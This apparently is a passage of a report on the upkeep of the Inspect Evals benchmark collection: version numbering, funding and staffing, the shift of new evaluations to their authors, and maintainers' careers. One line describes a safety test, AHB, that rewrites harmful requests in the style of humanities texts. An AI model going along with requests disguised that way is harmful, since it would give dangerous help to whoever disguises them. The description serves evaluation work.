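People who use ANIMA are supposed to cite the paper in which its creators introduced it. The maintainers receive no citation for five months of reviews and fixes, but their pay doesn't depend on citations.

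### Comparing scores after a fix

SWE-bench left its original items unchanged, which kept old and new scores comparable. Inspect Evals accepts fixes and labels each version of an evaluation with a number and a letter. Its *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains that the number goes up when a change could affect scores, and the letter changes when a change affects only how the evaluation is run. Replacing five questions moved ANIMA from 4-B to 5-B, and renaming it then moved it to 5-C.

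The maintainers illustrate the problem with made-up scores on MLE-bench, a test of machine learning engineering. GPT-4o gets 90.9% on version 3, and GPT-5 gets 95.5% on version 4, which allows more time per task. GPT-4o gets 92.0% on version 4, which reduces the gap from 4.6 points to 3.5. The two original scores have standard errors of about 6 and 4.4 points, so the standard error of their difference, the square root of the sum of their squares, is about 7.4 points. Both gaps are well below that, so they could easily be due to chance.

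Correcting a benchmark creates work for its users as well as its maintainers. To compare models fairly, users have to pay to rerun old models on the corrected version or find someone who has already done it, so some may reasonably prefer a slightly faulty test that never changes.

### Who pays, and how much

AISI paid for developing and maintaining the collection, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. Arcadia Impact has managed the collection under contract since January 2025. That September, it published an appeal for more money and valued its work up to then at about £110,000.

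Arcadia Impact had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5. Because of budget limits and a new requirement to include value added tax, it expected to receive £53,000 for September to November, enough for only 1.2. It aimed to answer bug reports and proposed changes within three days. It estimated that meeting this target at least 80% of the time would take 68 hours of engineers' work, presumably per week, but it expected to have fewer than 45.

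Donors on the funding site Manifund gave the remaining $50,000 for the collection, which government testers in two countries have used. Two of the donors, the AI safety researchers Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that a larger funder should take over.

The donations brought the budget for the three months to about £90,000. Inspect Evals had around 90 evaluations at the time, so this works out to £1,000 per evaluation, or £4,000 a year. The true cost of upkeep was probably lower, because the same staff also added new evaluations and worked on tools. This is modest compared with the millions a year that one dataset curator interviewed by Zhao and colleagues had in mind, though keeping code running is much cheaper than replacing thousands of lost photos.

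Arcadia Impact argued that researchers who create evaluations have too little incentive to check them thoroughly or write good software. It had an interest in saying so because it was asking for money to do that work, but it also had detailed comments from six people at AISI and two at CAISI, the US government's counterpart. Users reported that some evaluations crashed and some gave different results without warning after other software changed. Some users didn't trust the collection's code and ran their own checks, duplicating one another's work.

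Few of the developers in Li and colleagues' study had anything like this feedback. A contract gives maintainers both a wage and a customer who complains when something breaks. The effects of the two may be hard to separate, because organisations that depend on an evaluation are also the most likely to pay for its upkeep.

### New evaluations go back to their authors

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Contributors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file with its location. The maintainers gave two main reasons. With so many evaluations in one package, an update that one needed could break another. Thorough checks also discouraged contributors and took more work than the team could sustain as the collection grew.

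Under the new arrangement, most quality checks inform users but do not prevent an evaluation from being listed. One new entry in Inspect Evals, *AHB*, is a safety test that rewrites harmful requests in the style of humanities texts. Its page has a "Maintained By" line and advises users to review the outside code before running it. The entry refers to one exact version of that code, so a later correction will presumably not reach users until somebody updates the entry.

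Inspect Evals still welcomes fixes to the roughly 120 evaluations it already holds. For new ones, most of the upkeep returns to the authors, who often have little reason to do it. A credit line gives them some public recognition, but this probably won't keep many of them working on an old benchmark for years.

AI tools may make maintenance easier. The maintainers encourage contributors to use coding agents, and an automated system based on a language model reviews each proposed change first. A person must still review and test all the code that agents write. If agents take over most routine repairs, authors might keep more benchmarks running without pay, and paid maintenance jobs might also become fewer. Neither effect is visible yet in the project's published figures.

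### What the work does for a career

Arcadia Impact's appeal listed six people whose expected hours add up to between 109 and 133 a week, or about three full-time jobs. Only one of the six was due to work full time, and most had part-time contracts. The others included an engineer at an Australian bank who contributed 15 to 20 hours a week and a student who worked 10 to 15 hours alongside an honours degree. AISI's funding at that point ran for three months.

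Matt Fisher is the clearest example of maintenance leading to a job. He started as a volunteer in July 2024 and became the project's main senior engineer, on a paid contract, in January 2025. He already had 20 years of software experience, so his route may not be open to a recent graduate. Jay Bailey moved the other way, from a research post at AISI to technical lead of the collection. Alexander Putilin combined a few hours a week on Inspect Evals with contract work for Anthropic, but he had previously worked at Facebook, and there is no sign that his work on the collection led to the Anthropic contract.

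These are individual cases from a document meant to impress donors. They show that maintaining evaluations can be paid work, and that at least one volunteer became a paid maintainer. The appeal doesn't state anyone's pay, how maintainers earn promotion, or what happened to the volunteers who never got a contract. Some of those volunteers may have benefited in other ways. One contributor, a software engineer at Cloudera, said the work had improved his technical skills.

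The people in these examples were mostly software engineers, so their experience is a poor guide to how a university would value the same work. Abbas and colleagues did write a paper based on this work, which they presented as a poster at a 2025 ICML workshop on open-source software. Workshop papers usually count for less than papers in the main programme.

That paper has only three authors. The acknowledgements name several other maintainers and managers but thank the volunteers as a group, so a volunteer who spent five weeks rewriting a benchmark has no publication to list. The volunteer does have a public record of the work, because each evaluation's changelog links to the code and discussion on GitHub. An engineering manager could use that record to judge the work, but it doesn't add to the volunteer's citation count.
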